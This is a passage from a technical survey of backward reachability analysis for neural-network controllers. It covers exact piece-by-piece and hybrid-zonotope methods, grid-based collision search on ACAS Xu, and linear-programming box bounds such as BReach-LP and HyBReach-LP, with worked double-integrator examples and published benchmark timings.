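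For the steep cart, the region is [−0.5, 2.5]. When the cart's position is between 0.9 and 1.2, the network's output lies between −1 and −0.8, which puts the next position between −0.1 and 0.4. None of these next positions is on the damaged stretch, so the program can discard that part of the region without inverting the network.

Some backward computation becomes possible once every neuron has a bounded range. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) works with networks whose activation functions are polynomials. It starts from a box of inputs, bounds each neuron going forward, and then uses the target to narrow those bounds going backward. On the way back, it inverts only neurons it has proved monotone over their current range. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the box or the ranges of a few neurons, choosing the split it expects to tighten the bounds most. It splits only a few neurons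 because halving the range of every neuron in a 400-neuron network could create 2⁴⁰⁰ cases.

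## Exact backward sets from the network's linear pieces

If the plant is linear, the pattern-by-pattern method of the last section also gives exact backprojection sets for larger ReLU controllers, as long as a program can process every pattern that occurs. Within a box-shaped operating region, the states that share a pattern form a polytope, called a piece, on which the network is affine (linear plus a constant). The exact one-step backprojection set of a target polytope is therefore a union of polytopes, at most one from each piece.

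### The inequalities for one piece

Take a network with two hidden layers. Let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active neuron in the layer and a 0 for each inactive one. The inputs to the neurons are then

first layer: W₁x + b₁

second layer: W₂Λ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Both expressions are affine in x because the pattern fixes Λ₁. The input must be at least zero for an active neuron and at most zero for an inactive one, which gives one linear inequality per neuron. Together these inequalities, Fx ≤ g, describe the piece. On it, the network's output is

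π(x) = W₃Λ₂(W₂Λ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Cx + d

and the next state is (A + BC)x + Bd + c. If the target set is the polytope Hy ≤ h, the piece contributes every state x that satisfies

Fx ≤ g

H(A + BC)x ≤ h − H(Bd + c)

The method does not need to invert the matrix A + BC, so it works even when the closed loop maps different states to the same successor.

In the steep cart's middle piece, for example, the neurons' inequalities require x to be between 0 and 1, and the target's require it to be between −0.5 and 0.5, so x must be in [0, 0.5].

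To go back another step, a program takes the union it just computed as the new target and repeats the calculation for each pair of a piece and a polytope in the union. With K pieces, k steps can produce up to Kᵏ polytopes, although most combinations are usually empty.

### Marching from piece to piece

Vincent and Schwager's *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) visits only the on/off patterns that occur. The algorithm starts from any state that is not on a boundary between pieces, runs the network there, records which neurons are active, and then writes down the inequalities that define that piece.

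Many of these inequalities are redundant, because other neurons already impose tighter limits. To test an inequality aᵀx ≤ b, the algorithm removes it and maximises aᵀx subject to the rest. If the maximum is no greater than b, the inequality is redundant. This takes at most one linear program per neuron, and a faster test with a bounding box first identifies about 90% of the redundant inequalities. Each remaining inequality corresponds to a face of the piece, with a neighbouring piece on the other side.

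To find the neighbour's pattern, the program sometimes has to flip other neurons besides the one that defines the shared face. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes h = ReLU(x) and a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(h). At x = −1 both are inactive. Flipping only the first gives a pattern that requires x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, which holds only at x = 0. The true neighbour has both neurons active. The second neuron's inequality doesn't show that it switches on at the same face, because its input is constantly zero while x is negative and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

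The 2020 rule updates every neuron whose inequality either coincides with the face or vanishes in this way. It flips such a neuron unless its new inequality vanishes too. That works in the example above but fails if the second neuron computes ReLU(−h), because that neuron stays inactive on both sides. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in a longer paper also titled *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, correct the rule and prove the new version correct. The new rule goes through the affected neurons layer by layer and sets each one so that its new inequality holds on the far side of the face. All other neurons keep their setting.

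The algorithm adds each new pattern to a list and continues until the list is empty. Because the pieces fill the region without gaps, crossing faces eventually leads to every piece. For backward analysis, the algorithm intersects each piece with the preimage of the target as soon as it finds the piece. It can do this for several targets in one run.

To handle several time steps, the program can chain copies of the network and treat them as one deeper network. Fifty steps of a 12-neuron network become one step of a 600-neuron network. In the paper's examples, the network usually represents the whole closed loop, including learned dynamics. The method also works for a network controlling a known linear plant, because the closed loop is then affine on each of the controller's linear pieces.

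### What the search finds, and how fast

The march produces correct results before it finishes, which helps most when the system is unsafe. Exact methods that work through the network layer by layer must finish the whole computation before they produce any results. In both papers, Vincent and Schwager compare the approaches on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 networks. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons and selects one of five advisories. They test the property that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

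On two networks that violate the property, the march found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest other exact method took 5.45 and 6.66 seconds. On two networks that satisfy it, the march had to visit every piece in the tested region and took 19.72 and 31.92 seconds, about twice as long as that method. The test checked only single network outputs and did not include aircraft motion.

The two papers also analyse systems that evolve over time, and all three in the table below have just two state variables.

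| System | Steps covered at once | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 50 | 2,781 | 87 seconds |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 10 | 33,946, of which 2,735 explored | 1 minute |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1 | 93,298 | 44 hours |

The 87 seconds reported for the pendulum was the time for a forward run. For the backward run, Vincent and Schwager asked from which starting states the pendulum would be within 5 degrees of rest, moving at no more than 2 degrees per second, after 50 steps. They found only states with positive angles, although a real pendulum behaves the same on both sides. The exact set thus exposed an error in the learned model. A box around the set would probably have revealed less about the cause of the error.

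In the other two systems, the target is a region the system should reach. The program starts from a small region around a stable resting state and works backward to find more states that settle there. Vincent and Schwager speed this up when the closed loop is a homeomorphism, meaning a continuous, one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so the program can start inside the preimage and never has to cross a piece outside it. For the oscillator, this cut the time from 16 minutes to one.

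To check the condition, the program computes the determinants of the top-left blocks (1 × 1, 2 × 2 and so on) of the closed loop's matrix on each piece. If the determinants of each size have the same nonzero sign on every piece, the function is a homeomorphism. The first cart passes, with slopes of 1 and ½, but the steep cart fails, with slopes of 1, −1 and 1. The steep cart's backprojection set has two separate parts, and without the check, a connected search starting at 0 would miss the second, [1.5, 2.5]. The program would then report a start at 2 as safe, even though the cart moves from there straight onto the damaged stretch.

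Vincent and Schwager were surprised by how many ordinary trained networks passed. One was the closed loop of the taxiing aircraft, which steers along a runway using images from a camera on its wing. A second network replaces the camera, predicting the image from the aircraft's position and heading, and a third represents the aircraft's motion. Vincent and Schwager listed the pieces once for a single step, then stepped back 51 times, merging polytopes after each step. This gave two regions, made up of 13,805 polytopes in total, from which the modelled aircraft settles at one of its two stable states. The sets are exact for these networks, but the guarantee doesn't cover any difference between the predicted and real images.

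### The whole network as one set

Another way to avoid listing the pieces is to describe all of them at once and leave it to a solver to pick out the ones that matter. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, do this with a set representation that Bird and colleagues had introduced for systems that switch between modes. Besides the generators of an ordinary zonotope, a hybrid zonotope has binary generators, whose scaling factors can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that all the factors must satisfy:

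{c + Gξ + Es : −1 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1, sⱼ = −1 or 1, Pξ + Qs = r}

Fixing the values of the q binary factors s gives a convex polytope, possibly empty. The set is a union of up to 2^q such polytopes, so it can be nonconvex or disconnected.

A single ReLU shows how the encoding works. For inputs z between −α and β, its graph consists of two line segments, one flat and one rising. Zhang and colleagues write the points (z, y) of the graph with four continuous factors and one binary factor:

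z = ½β(1 − ξ₂) − ½α(ξ₁ + s)

y = ½β(1 − ξ₂)

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + s = 1

ξ₂ + ξ₄ − s = 1

If the binary factor s is 1, the last equation becomes ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2, which forces ξ₂ to be 1. The neuron is then off: the output y is zero, and z can range from −α to 0. If s = −1, the third equation forces ξ₁ to be 1. The neuron is then on, and z and y are equal and can take any value from 0 to β.

Connecting a neuron to the previous layer takes one more equation, which brings the total per neuron to four continuous generators, one binary generator and three constraints. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same counts for forward analysis in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*. Both methods improve on *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022), which split the set in two at each neuron,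 so the size of the set's description grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

Processing all the layers yields a single hybrid zonotope that contains exactly the pairs (x, π(x)) for states x in the operating region. To compute the backprojection set, the program takes a general pair (x, u) from this zonotope and a general point y from the target, adds the equations Ax + Bu = y, and keeps only x. This calculation has a closed form that only requires arranging known matrices into larger ones, not solving an optimisation problem. The result is also a hybrid zonotope, so it can serve as the target for the next backward step. Limits on the control input can also be represented exactly by adding two layers of ReLUs.

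For a controller with m neurons, a plant with n state variables and a box-shaped operating region, the description grows as follows.

| | Per neuron | Added per step | Total after five steps in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous generators | 4 | 4m + n | 352 |
| Binary generators | 1 | m | 85 |
| Constraints | 3 | 3m + n | 265 |

The example is a double integrator, in which the controller sets the acceleration of a point on a line. It has two state variables, and its controller has 15 neurons plus two more for the control limits. The totals include two generators for the target.

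### An avoidance test with no false alarms

With hybrid zonotopes, Zhang and colleagues check whether the initial set X₀ misses each backward set Pₖ by solving a mixed-integer linear program. They write one equation system for a point that belongs to both sets, drop the limits on the continuous factors, and minimise the largest absolute value among them. The binary factors must still be −1 or 1, which makes the problem mixed-integer. If the minimum is at most 1, factors within the limits exist and the sets share a point; otherwise, the sets are disjoint. They solve one such problem for each step up to the horizon.

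This test is both necessary and sufficient, so in exact arithmetic an alarm always corresponds to a real trajectory of the model. In the double-integrator example, the test proved the system safe over five steps. Two linear-programming algorithms by Rober, Everett and How raised false alarms because their boxes were larger than the true sets and overlapped the initial set.

Zhang and colleagues' exact method took 0.0452 seconds to compute the sets and 0.639 seconds to solve the mixed-integer programs. The other two algorithms took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds, but the comparison is rough because they ran in Python and the exact method ran in MATLAB. On a ground robot with four state variables and another 15-neuron controller, the exact method took 0.0116 seconds to compute the sets and 0.745 seconds to solve the programs.

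In both examples, the tests take most of the time. Writing down a hybrid zonotope is quick because it postpones finding out which on/off patterns are possible. In a preprint of the same paper, Zhang and colleagues computed 50 exact backward sets for the earlier pendulum in 0.891 seconds, compared with 69.844 seconds for the marching algorithm. But the marching algorithm returns an explicit list of polytopes, whereas the hybrid zonotope still contains every combination of its binary factors. After five steps it had 60 binary factors, or about 10¹⁸ combinations, and only 31 of these combinations gave a nonempty polytope. Plotting the set or measuring its area still requires finding those 31.

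If the mixed-integer programs take too long to solve, one can let the binary factors take any value between −1 and 1. The tests then become linear programs, but the set becomes a convex outer approximation, so false alarms become possible again. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using piecewise-linear bounds to extend the method to nonlinear plants.

### Collisions found by rounding the state

The networks in ACAS Xu are too large for either method to cover the system's full operating range over a whole encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) avoids analysing the networks' pieces by rounding the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft to a grid before passing them to the networks. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, which a program can find by running the network once. This works for networks of any size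 and with any type of layer.

Once a second, the system advises its own aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". It has one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The study makes the controller's task easy by assuming that both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft follows each advisory at once. The aircraft count as colliding if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation. Each encounter begins with them more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range.

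While an advisory is in force, the motion follows a linear rule in eight variables, the positions and velocities of both aircraft, and a matrix can reverse it exactly. The advisory itself is the only unknown, so the program proceeds by trial:

1. It takes a polytope of collision states, assumes an advisory for the last second, and computes where the aircraft were one second earlier.
2. It lists the grid cells that this earlier polytope touches and runs the network on each. As the choice of network depends on the advisory before that, it tries all five possibilities.
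3. It keeps the cells where the network does issue the assumed advisory and discards the rest.
4. If a remaining cell lies beyond the system's range, the program has found a path from a valid start to a collision. Otherwise it repeats the procedure from the remaining cells.

Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 cases, using a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. They set out to prove safety, but on a server with 128 virtual processors the program usually found a collision in less than a minute. They replayed these encounters with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to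 the intruder jumped from −π to π. They suspect this jump in the network's input was the cause.

Some of these cases would have been hard to find by random simulation. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were closing vertically, and only about seven ended in a collision. In those collisions, the aircraft using the system flew at no more than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with it flying at 964. The search was also faster than an earlier forward analysis of a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, which took 227 processor hours for one fixed pair of speeds. With the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved their rounded system safe in about a minute.

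### What a proof about the rounded system is worth

That last comparison is uneven because rounding changes the controller. The forward analysis bounds the network's output over whole cells, while the backward search evaluates it at only one point in each. The original network may issue other advisories elsewhere in a cell.

The steep cart shows how much this can matter. Suppose its position is rounded to the middle of a cell one unit wide. The network then receives 0.5 for every position from 0 to 1 and outputs 0, so a cart that starts between 0.1 and 0.4 never moves and never touches the damaged stretch. A proof that the rounded cart is safe would be correct, but the real cart, starting from the same positions, is on the damaged stretch one step later, between 0.6 and 0.9. With cells a quarter of a unit wide, the rounded cart also lands there, and the search finds the danger.

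Bak and Tran show that if they keep refining the grid, they will eventually either find a collision in the original system or prove the rounded one safe. They note that proving the rounded system safe does not prove the original safe. With the controlled aircraft's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000, they found a collision in the original system.

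The objection therefore applies only to the safety proofs, since the replays confirmed the collisions. It no longer applies if engineers build the rounding into the aircraft, because the proofs are then about the controller that flies. Bak and Tran propose this for certification and expect a small loss in performance. The remaining gaps are that the analysis assumes idealised flight and checks for collisions only once a second, though Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets could cover the time in between.

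### Where exactness stops being affordable

The main obstacle for the marching algorithm is the number of pieces. Vincent and Schwager cite a rule of thumb that a network with m neurons and n inputs has about mⁿ patterns. For 300 neurons, that is 90,000 patterns with two inputs but about 2.4 trillion with five, as in ACAS Xu. The algorithm could handle the ACAS Xu networks only because the tested property confines the inputs to a small part of their range. Vincent and Schwager report between 10⁵ and 10⁶ pieces in a given input set for networks with a few hundred neurons. They also know of no method that estimates the number accurately without listing the pieces, so an engineer may run the algorithm for days before finding out that it is impractical for a given problem.

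More steps make more pieces, though far fewer than the worst case allows. The learned oscillator has 248 pieces for one step and 33,946 for ten, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁴ for ten. The computation can still be slow when the model has few pieces. Vincent and Schwager also computed the states from which some choice of torque can keep a pendulum within its limits forever. The model had only 217 pieces, but the computation took 61 backward steps and 10 hours, because each step had to eliminate the torque from a growing collection of polytopes.

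Hybrid zonotopes shift this difficulty to the solver. The set's description grows only linearly, but the number of combinations of binary values can double with each binary factor. The double integrator needed 85 binary factors for five steps. A 300-neuron controller would need 6,000 for twenty steps, and the published examples give no evidence that a solver could reliably handle so many. Rober and colleagues regard exact sets as intractable, which is true for controllers of that size but not for ones with 15 neurons.

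One remedy is to use binary factors only where they are needed. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) first bounds the input of every neuron. A neuron that is always on or always off within those bounds needs no binary factor. This matters more for recurrent networks, which carry hidden values from one step to the next. Because the state alone does not determine the next state in these networks, the paper builds a set that pairs each initial state directly with the state several steps later.

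Even so, they had to cap the number of binary factors. For a neuron whose input ranges from −α to β, the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph is a triangle with area αβ/2. The program ranks the undecided neurons by this area and replaces enough of them with their triangles to stay under the cap. The sets are exact if the cap is high enough and outer approximations otherwise.

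## Bounding backprojection sets with linear programs

When a controller has too many linear pieces to list, an outer approximation can still prove that the system avoids an unsafe set. Rober and colleagues introduced BReach-LP in a 2022 conference paper. It encloses each backprojection set of a linear plant in one box and finds its sides with linear programs.

BReach-LP adapts a procedure that Everett and colleagues published a year earlier for inner approximations. That procedure ends in a closed-form formula that does not work for outer approximations, so BReach-LP solves optimisation problems instead.

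### One step back

The plant is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c, and the target T, the control limits U and the operating region X are all convex polytopes.

**Step 1.** Ignore the network and draw a box around the backreachable set. For each state variable xᵢ, find the maximum and the minimum of xᵢ subject to

Ax + Bu + c in T

u in U

x in X

The maximum is the box's upper limit for that variable and the minimum is its lower limit. Call this box D₁.

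**Step 2.** Bound the network over D₁ by two affine functions, so that for every x in D₁

Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α

**Step 3.** For each xᵢ, find the maximum and the minimum again, this time subject to

Ax + Bu + c in T

Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α

x in D₁

These limits define a smaller box, O₁, which is the outer approximation.

Both 2022 papers by Rober and colleagues swap "min" and "max" in these formulas, which makes each variable's upper limit a minimum. Their algorithm listings have them in the right places. The conference paper also omits the constraint x ∈ X from step 1, and the follow-up adds it. Without that constraint, D₁ can be unbounded if A has no inverse.

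If the network's outputs stay within the control limits, every state in the backprojection set is in the backreachable set, and therefore in D₁. The bounds from step 2 hold on D₁, so each of these states, together with the control input the network computes for it, satisfies the constraints of step 3 and lies in O₁. The box O₁ therefore contains the whole backprojection set.

The proof fails if the network can output commands beyond the actuators' limits. Everett and colleagues handle this case by adding two ReLU layers, as in the hybrid-zonotope method, but here the extra layers also need bounds and can make the result looser.

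Rober and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler method of cutting D₁ into cells, pushing each cell forward through the loop and keeping those whose successors touch the target, because a controller may steer in opposite directions on the two sides of a boundary. A cell that straddles the boundary then spreads out in both directions, and a single convex shape around its successors also covers the gap between them.

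### Two lines for every neuron

For step 2, BReach-LP uses the CROWN algorithm. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN to certify that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. CROWN replaces each neuron's activation function with a line above it and a line below it.

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and h. If the neuron is always on or always off over this range, one line is exact. Otherwise, the best upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

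ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

For the lower bound, any line az with a between 0 and 1 will do. The area between this line and the ReLU is

(1 − a)h²/2 + al²/2

This expression is linear in a, so it is smallest at a = 0 or a = 1. CROWN takes a = 1 when h is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise.

The algorithm then works from the output layer back to the state. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. To bound it from above, CROWN replaces each positively weighted neuron with its upper line and each negatively weighted neuron with its lower line. The result is affine in those neurons' inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before. Repeating the substitution leaves an affine function of the state alone. The lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

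To find l and h for a neuron deep in the network, the program first runs the same procedure on the part of the network that ends at that neuron. It then evaluates the resulting affine bounds over the box D₁. This needs no solver, because an affine function takes its extreme values at corners of a box and the signs of its coefficients determine which corners. For m layers of n neurons, the running time grows in proportion to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report computing bounds for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas the controllers that Rober and colleagues analyse have at most 40 neurons.

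CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. For positive inputs, the tanh curve bends downward, so any tangent lies above it and the chord between the ends of the range lies below it. For negative inputs, the tangent lies below the curve and the chord lies above it. For linear plants, BReach-LP therefore isn't limited to ReLU networks, unlike the exact methods in the previous section that work with linear pieces.

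### The first step for a double integrator

Rober and colleagues test their methods on a double integrator with a time step of one second. Writing the rows of a matrix between semicolons, the plant has

A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0.5; 1], c = 0

With position p, velocity v and acceleration u, this means

next position = p + v + 0.5u

next velocity = v + u

To work a step by hand, we choose a simple target and controller. The target has positions from 4 to 5 and velocities from −0.5 to 0.5, and the control limits are −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. The operating region is wide enough not to affect the result. The controller has two neurons:

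π(p, v) = ReLU(1 − p/2 − v) − ReLU(−1 − p/2 − v) − 1

It outputs −p/2 − v, clipped to the control limits, and brings the point to rest at the origin.

**Step 1** gives the box D₁, with positions from 3 to 6 and velocities from −1.5 to 1.5.

**Step 2** starts with the ranges of the neurons' inputs over D₁. The second neuron's input lies between −5.5 and −1, so this neuron is always off. The first neuron's input lies between −3.5 and 1. Its lower line is zero, since 1 is less than 3.5, and its upper line is (z + 3.5)/4.5. Substituting these into the network gives

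−1 ≤ π(p, v) ≤ −(p + 2v)/9

**Step 3** solves four linear programs. The largest possible position is 5.2, which occurs at v = 0.1 and u = −0.6. This input takes the system to position 5 and velocity −0.5, a corner of the target. The real network outputs −1 in that state, which makes the next velocity −0.9, so the system misses the target. The relaxation therefore includes a state that is safe under the real controller.

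The exact backprojection set is a parallelogram with corners at (4, 0.5), (5, 0.5), (4, 1.5) and (3, 1.5). The network applies maximum braking in all of these states. The table compares the boxes.

| Box | Position | Velocity | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backreachable box D₁ | 3 to 6 | −1.5 to 1.5 | 9 |
| Box using only −1 ≤ u ≤ 0 | 3 to 5.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 5 |
| BReach-LP's box O₁ | 3 to 5.2 | −0.03 to 1.5 | 3.37 |
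| Tightest box around the exact set | 3 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 |

The second row uses the lowest and highest outputs that CROWN's bounds allow anywhere in D₁, without relating them to the state. Everett and colleagues criticise this approach in earlier work because it assumes that the network could apply both extremes in every state. Bounds that vary with the state cut the area by a third here.

Even the tightest box has twice the area of the exact set.

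### Three ways to go back further

BReach-LP goes back another step by treating O₁ as the new target and repeating the procedure. Each step is concrete, meaning that it keeps only the box and discards the constraints that produced it. The result is still an outer approximation, but the extra states in the corners of each box carry over into the next step. This build-up of error is called the wrapping effect. In the example, O₁ has a corner at position 5.2 and velocity 1.5. Even the hardest braking takes the point from there to position 6.2, well past the target, but the second step still collects states that lead to this corner.

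A symbolic computation avoids some of it by keeping the constraints of all later steps in each linear program. Let yⱼ be the state with j steps left before the target, and uⱼ the input applied there. To find the box for k steps, the program maximises and minimises each variable of yₖ subject to

yₖ in Dₖ

yⱼ₋₁ = Ayⱼ + Buⱼ + c, for j = k, …, 1

Φⱼyⱼ + βⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ Ψⱼyⱼ + αⱼ, for j = k, …, 1

yⱼ in Oⱼ, for j = k − 1, …, 1

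y₀ in T

A state now qualifies only if some sequence of inputs within the network's bounds carries it all the way to the target; reaching a corner of Oₖ₋₁ is no longer enough. The real trajectory of any state in the backprojection set satisfies all these constraints, because every state along it lies in the corresponding box and every input lies within the bounds. The new box therefore contains every dangerous state.

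HyBReach-LP, from the follow-up by Rober and colleagues, solves these programs as it steps backward in time. ReBReach-LP, from the conference paper, first runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon, then makes a second pass with the longer constraint list. In the second pass, it bounds the network over the box Oₖ that BReach-LP found, which is usually much smaller than the backreachable box Dₖ. HyBReach-LP uses Dₖ because it hasn't yet computed Oₖ at step k. For the later steps of the trajectory, both methods use network bounds over the boxes already computed for those steps.

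The three methods give the following results on the second step of the hand-worked example when no box is divided into regions. The error is the area of the computed box minus the area of the tightest box, divided by the area of the tightest box.

| Method | Position | Velocity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 1 to 5.06 | −0.04 to 2.5 | 2.45 |
| HyBReach-LP | 1 to 4.30 | 0.74 to 2.5 | 0.94 |
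| ReBReach-LP | 1 to 4.10 | 1.23 to 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Tightest box | 1 to 4 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 |

Over O₁ both neurons are off, so CROWN's lower and upper bounds on u₁ are both −1. The two symbolic methods, HyBReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, therefore require the state after one step to lie in the exact parallelogram, while BReach-LP accepts any state in the box O₁. The results of the two symbolic methods differ only because they bound the network over different regions for the earlier input, u₂.

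The extra accuracy requires more computation. With n state variables, N steps and each region divided into r parts, BReach-LP and HyBReach-LP solve 2nrN linear programs under the network's bounds. ReBReach-LP solves 2nr(2N − 1), because its second pass repeats every step except the first. All three also need 2nN programs for the backreachable boxes. For two variables, five steps and undivided regions, the totals are 40 programs for BReach-LP or HyBReach-LP and 56 for ReBReach-LP. The symbolic programs also grow with the horizon. A program for k steps has k states and k inputs as unknowns, or 3k numbers for the double integrator. Linear programs of this size are quick to solve, so Rober and colleagues can keep every later step when the plant is linear.

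### The published comparison

The follow-up compares the methods on the same double integrator with a larger controller. This network has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons and was trained to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead and applies the first input of its plan. Rober and colleagues estimated the true backprojection sets by simulating the system from randomly chosen states, then measured the error at the last step with the formula above.

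| Method | Final error | Time with the original code (s) | Time with the faster code (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.540 | 0.855 |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.410 | 1.425 |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.243 | 0.838 |

BReach-LP's error of 24.5 means that its last box has 25.5 times the area of the tightest box. The ratio is about 4 for ReBReach-LP and 5.7 for HyBReach-LP.

The faster code uses a feature of the modelling software that handles many similar linear programs efficiently, and it skips any program that cannot enlarge the box. Such programs arise when the method divides a region into parts, because a part may lie well inside the limits that other parts have already set. With these changes, HyBReach-LP takes no longer than BReach-LP and has less than a fifth of its error, so there is little reason to use BReach-LP on its own. ReBReach-LP is still the tightest but takes about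 1.7 times as long as HyBReach-LP. Rober and colleagues recommend HyBReach-LP as the default.

The conference paper's headline result, an 88% reduction in error, comes from an earlier run of the same test, in which ReBReach-LP lowered the final error from 21.96 to 2.74 and raised the time from 1.349 to 3.383 seconds. The error formula printed in that paper has its sign reversed and would make these errors negative. The follow-up corrects it.

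The ratios come from one small controller with two state variables, so they may not carry over to other systems. The error also compares boxes with boxes, so a method with zero error would still raise false alarms in the corners that the true set does not fill.

Dividing the backreachable box into smaller regions tightens the network's bounds, but Rober and colleagues found that some error remained even with a 100 by 100 grid. The symbolic constraints require a trajectory to pass through the boxes Oⱼ rather than the true sets inside them, which are unknown. A trajectory can therefore cross corners of several boxes that lie outside the true sets and still end in the target. Albool and Shoukry also identify the single box per time step as a possible source of looseness, and Rober and colleagues leave better-fitting shapes to future work. *BReach-LP* (Rober, 2023), a master's-level treatment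 of the approach, covers four variants and proves each sound.

### When the computation can stop

With exact sets, the computation can stop as soon as a new set lies inside the one before it. If Pₖ₊₁ lies inside Pₖ, any state that leads into Pₖ₊₁ in one step also leads into Pₖ, so Pₖ₊₂ lies inside Pₖ₊₁. Repeating this argument shows that all the remaining sets lie inside Pₖ. If the initial set does not intersect any of the sets computed so far, the system is therefore safe for every horizon.

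The rule also applies to BReach-LP's boxes. Each box Oₖ₊₁ contains every state that leads into Oₖ. If Oₖ₊₁ lies inside Oₖ, it contains every state that leads into Oₖ₊₁ itself, and so it contains every true backprojection set from that step on.

The symbolic methods cannot safely stop just because one box lies inside the previous one. Their boxes have to contain the states that reach the target, but they may leave out other states that lead into Oₖ. Suppose a vehicle moves along numbered cells, and its controller sends it from cells 0 and 10 onto a damaged cell, from cell 5 to cell 0, and from cell 20 to cell 5. No other cell leads to any of these. The exact sets for one, two and three steps are {0, 10}, {5} and {20}. An ideal symbolic method would enclose the first set in the interval from 0 to 10 and the second in the single point 5, which lies inside that interval. Stopping there would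 miss cell 20. BReach-LP would continue, because its second interval has to include cell 20, which leads to cell 5 inside its first interval.

In their follow-up, Rober and colleagues therefore state the rule with a true set as the containing set. In practice this is usually the target T, which is known exactly. If O₁ lies inside T, so does every later backprojection set, and the system can enter the target only if it starts there. If a later box Oₖ is the first to lie inside T, any state that reaches the target in j + k steps also reaches it in j steps. Checking the initial set against T, O₁, …, Oₖ₋₁ then covers every horizon. The conclusion applies to the true sets, but a loose box computed for a later step might still extend outside T.

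The rule saves a lot of work when a controller steers firmly away from an obstacle. Rober and colleagues used it for a linearised quadrotor with six state variables and a controller of 40 neurons. They planned to check six steps, but the first box already lay inside the target, so they could have stopped after one. Whether this happens depends on how tight the first box is. For a ground robot with two state variables, Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, got the one-step set to fit inside the obstacle after 15 rounds of shrinking the region over which they bounded the network.

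## Shrinking the region over which the network is bounded

The methods of the last section bound the network before locating the dangerous states, so they start with bounds over the whole backreachable box. This box is large because it allows for every admissible input, and affine bounds over a large region are loose where the network is nonlinear. In the hand-worked double integrator, the box D₁ has nine times the area of the exact backprojection set. The network's output is constant on the exact set, so affine bounds over that set alone could be exact. But D₁ also contains states where the network commands less braking, which the bounds must also cover.

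### Splitting the backreachable box

One remedy is to cut the box into pieces, bound the network over each piece, solve the linear programs (LPs) for each, and draw a box around the results. Cutting D₁ at velocity 0 gives the tightest possible box, with an area of 2. In the upper half, both neurons are off and the bounds are exact. In the lower half, no state satisfies the constraints, so that half can be discarded. A cut at position 4.5 works less well because the first neuron can still be on or off in each half. It gives a box with an area of 2.91, compared with 3.37 for no cut.

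Uniform splitting cuts every variable into the same number of parts, so the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five parts per variable gives 25 pieces in two dimensions and 15,625 in six. Each piece requires two LPs per state variable and time step, so a six-step check in six dimensions requires 1,125,000 LPs.

Rober and colleagues introduced guided splitting to avoid spending this effort where it cannot help. The program first simulates random states from the backreachable box and draws a smaller box, Q, around those that reach the target. Every valid outer box must contain Q, so refining the bounds inside Q cannot shrink the outer box. The program then repeatedly splits the piece that extends farthest from Q. If that piece contains samples that reach the target, the cut keeps them all on one side; otherwise it goes through the middle. The program stops splitting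 a piece once it is very small or contains no state that satisfies the constraints. The samples only affect where the cuts go, and the pieces always cover the whole backreachable box, so an unlucky sample can waste time but cannot make the result unsound.

On the double integrator with the ten-neuron controller, guided splitting matched the accuracy of a 100 by 100 uniform grid in two seconds. A uniform 12 by 12 grid took five seconds and was less accurate.

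The difference is larger in six dimensions. Rober and colleagues timed four versions of HyBReach-LP on the linearised quadrotor:

| Version | Pieces per step | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform splitting | 15,625 | 3,796 |
| Uniform, with faster handling of similar LPs | 15,625 | 2,064 |
| Uniform, also skipping LPs that cannot enlarge the box | 15,625 | 1,365 |
| Guided, with both software changes | up to 750 | 28 |

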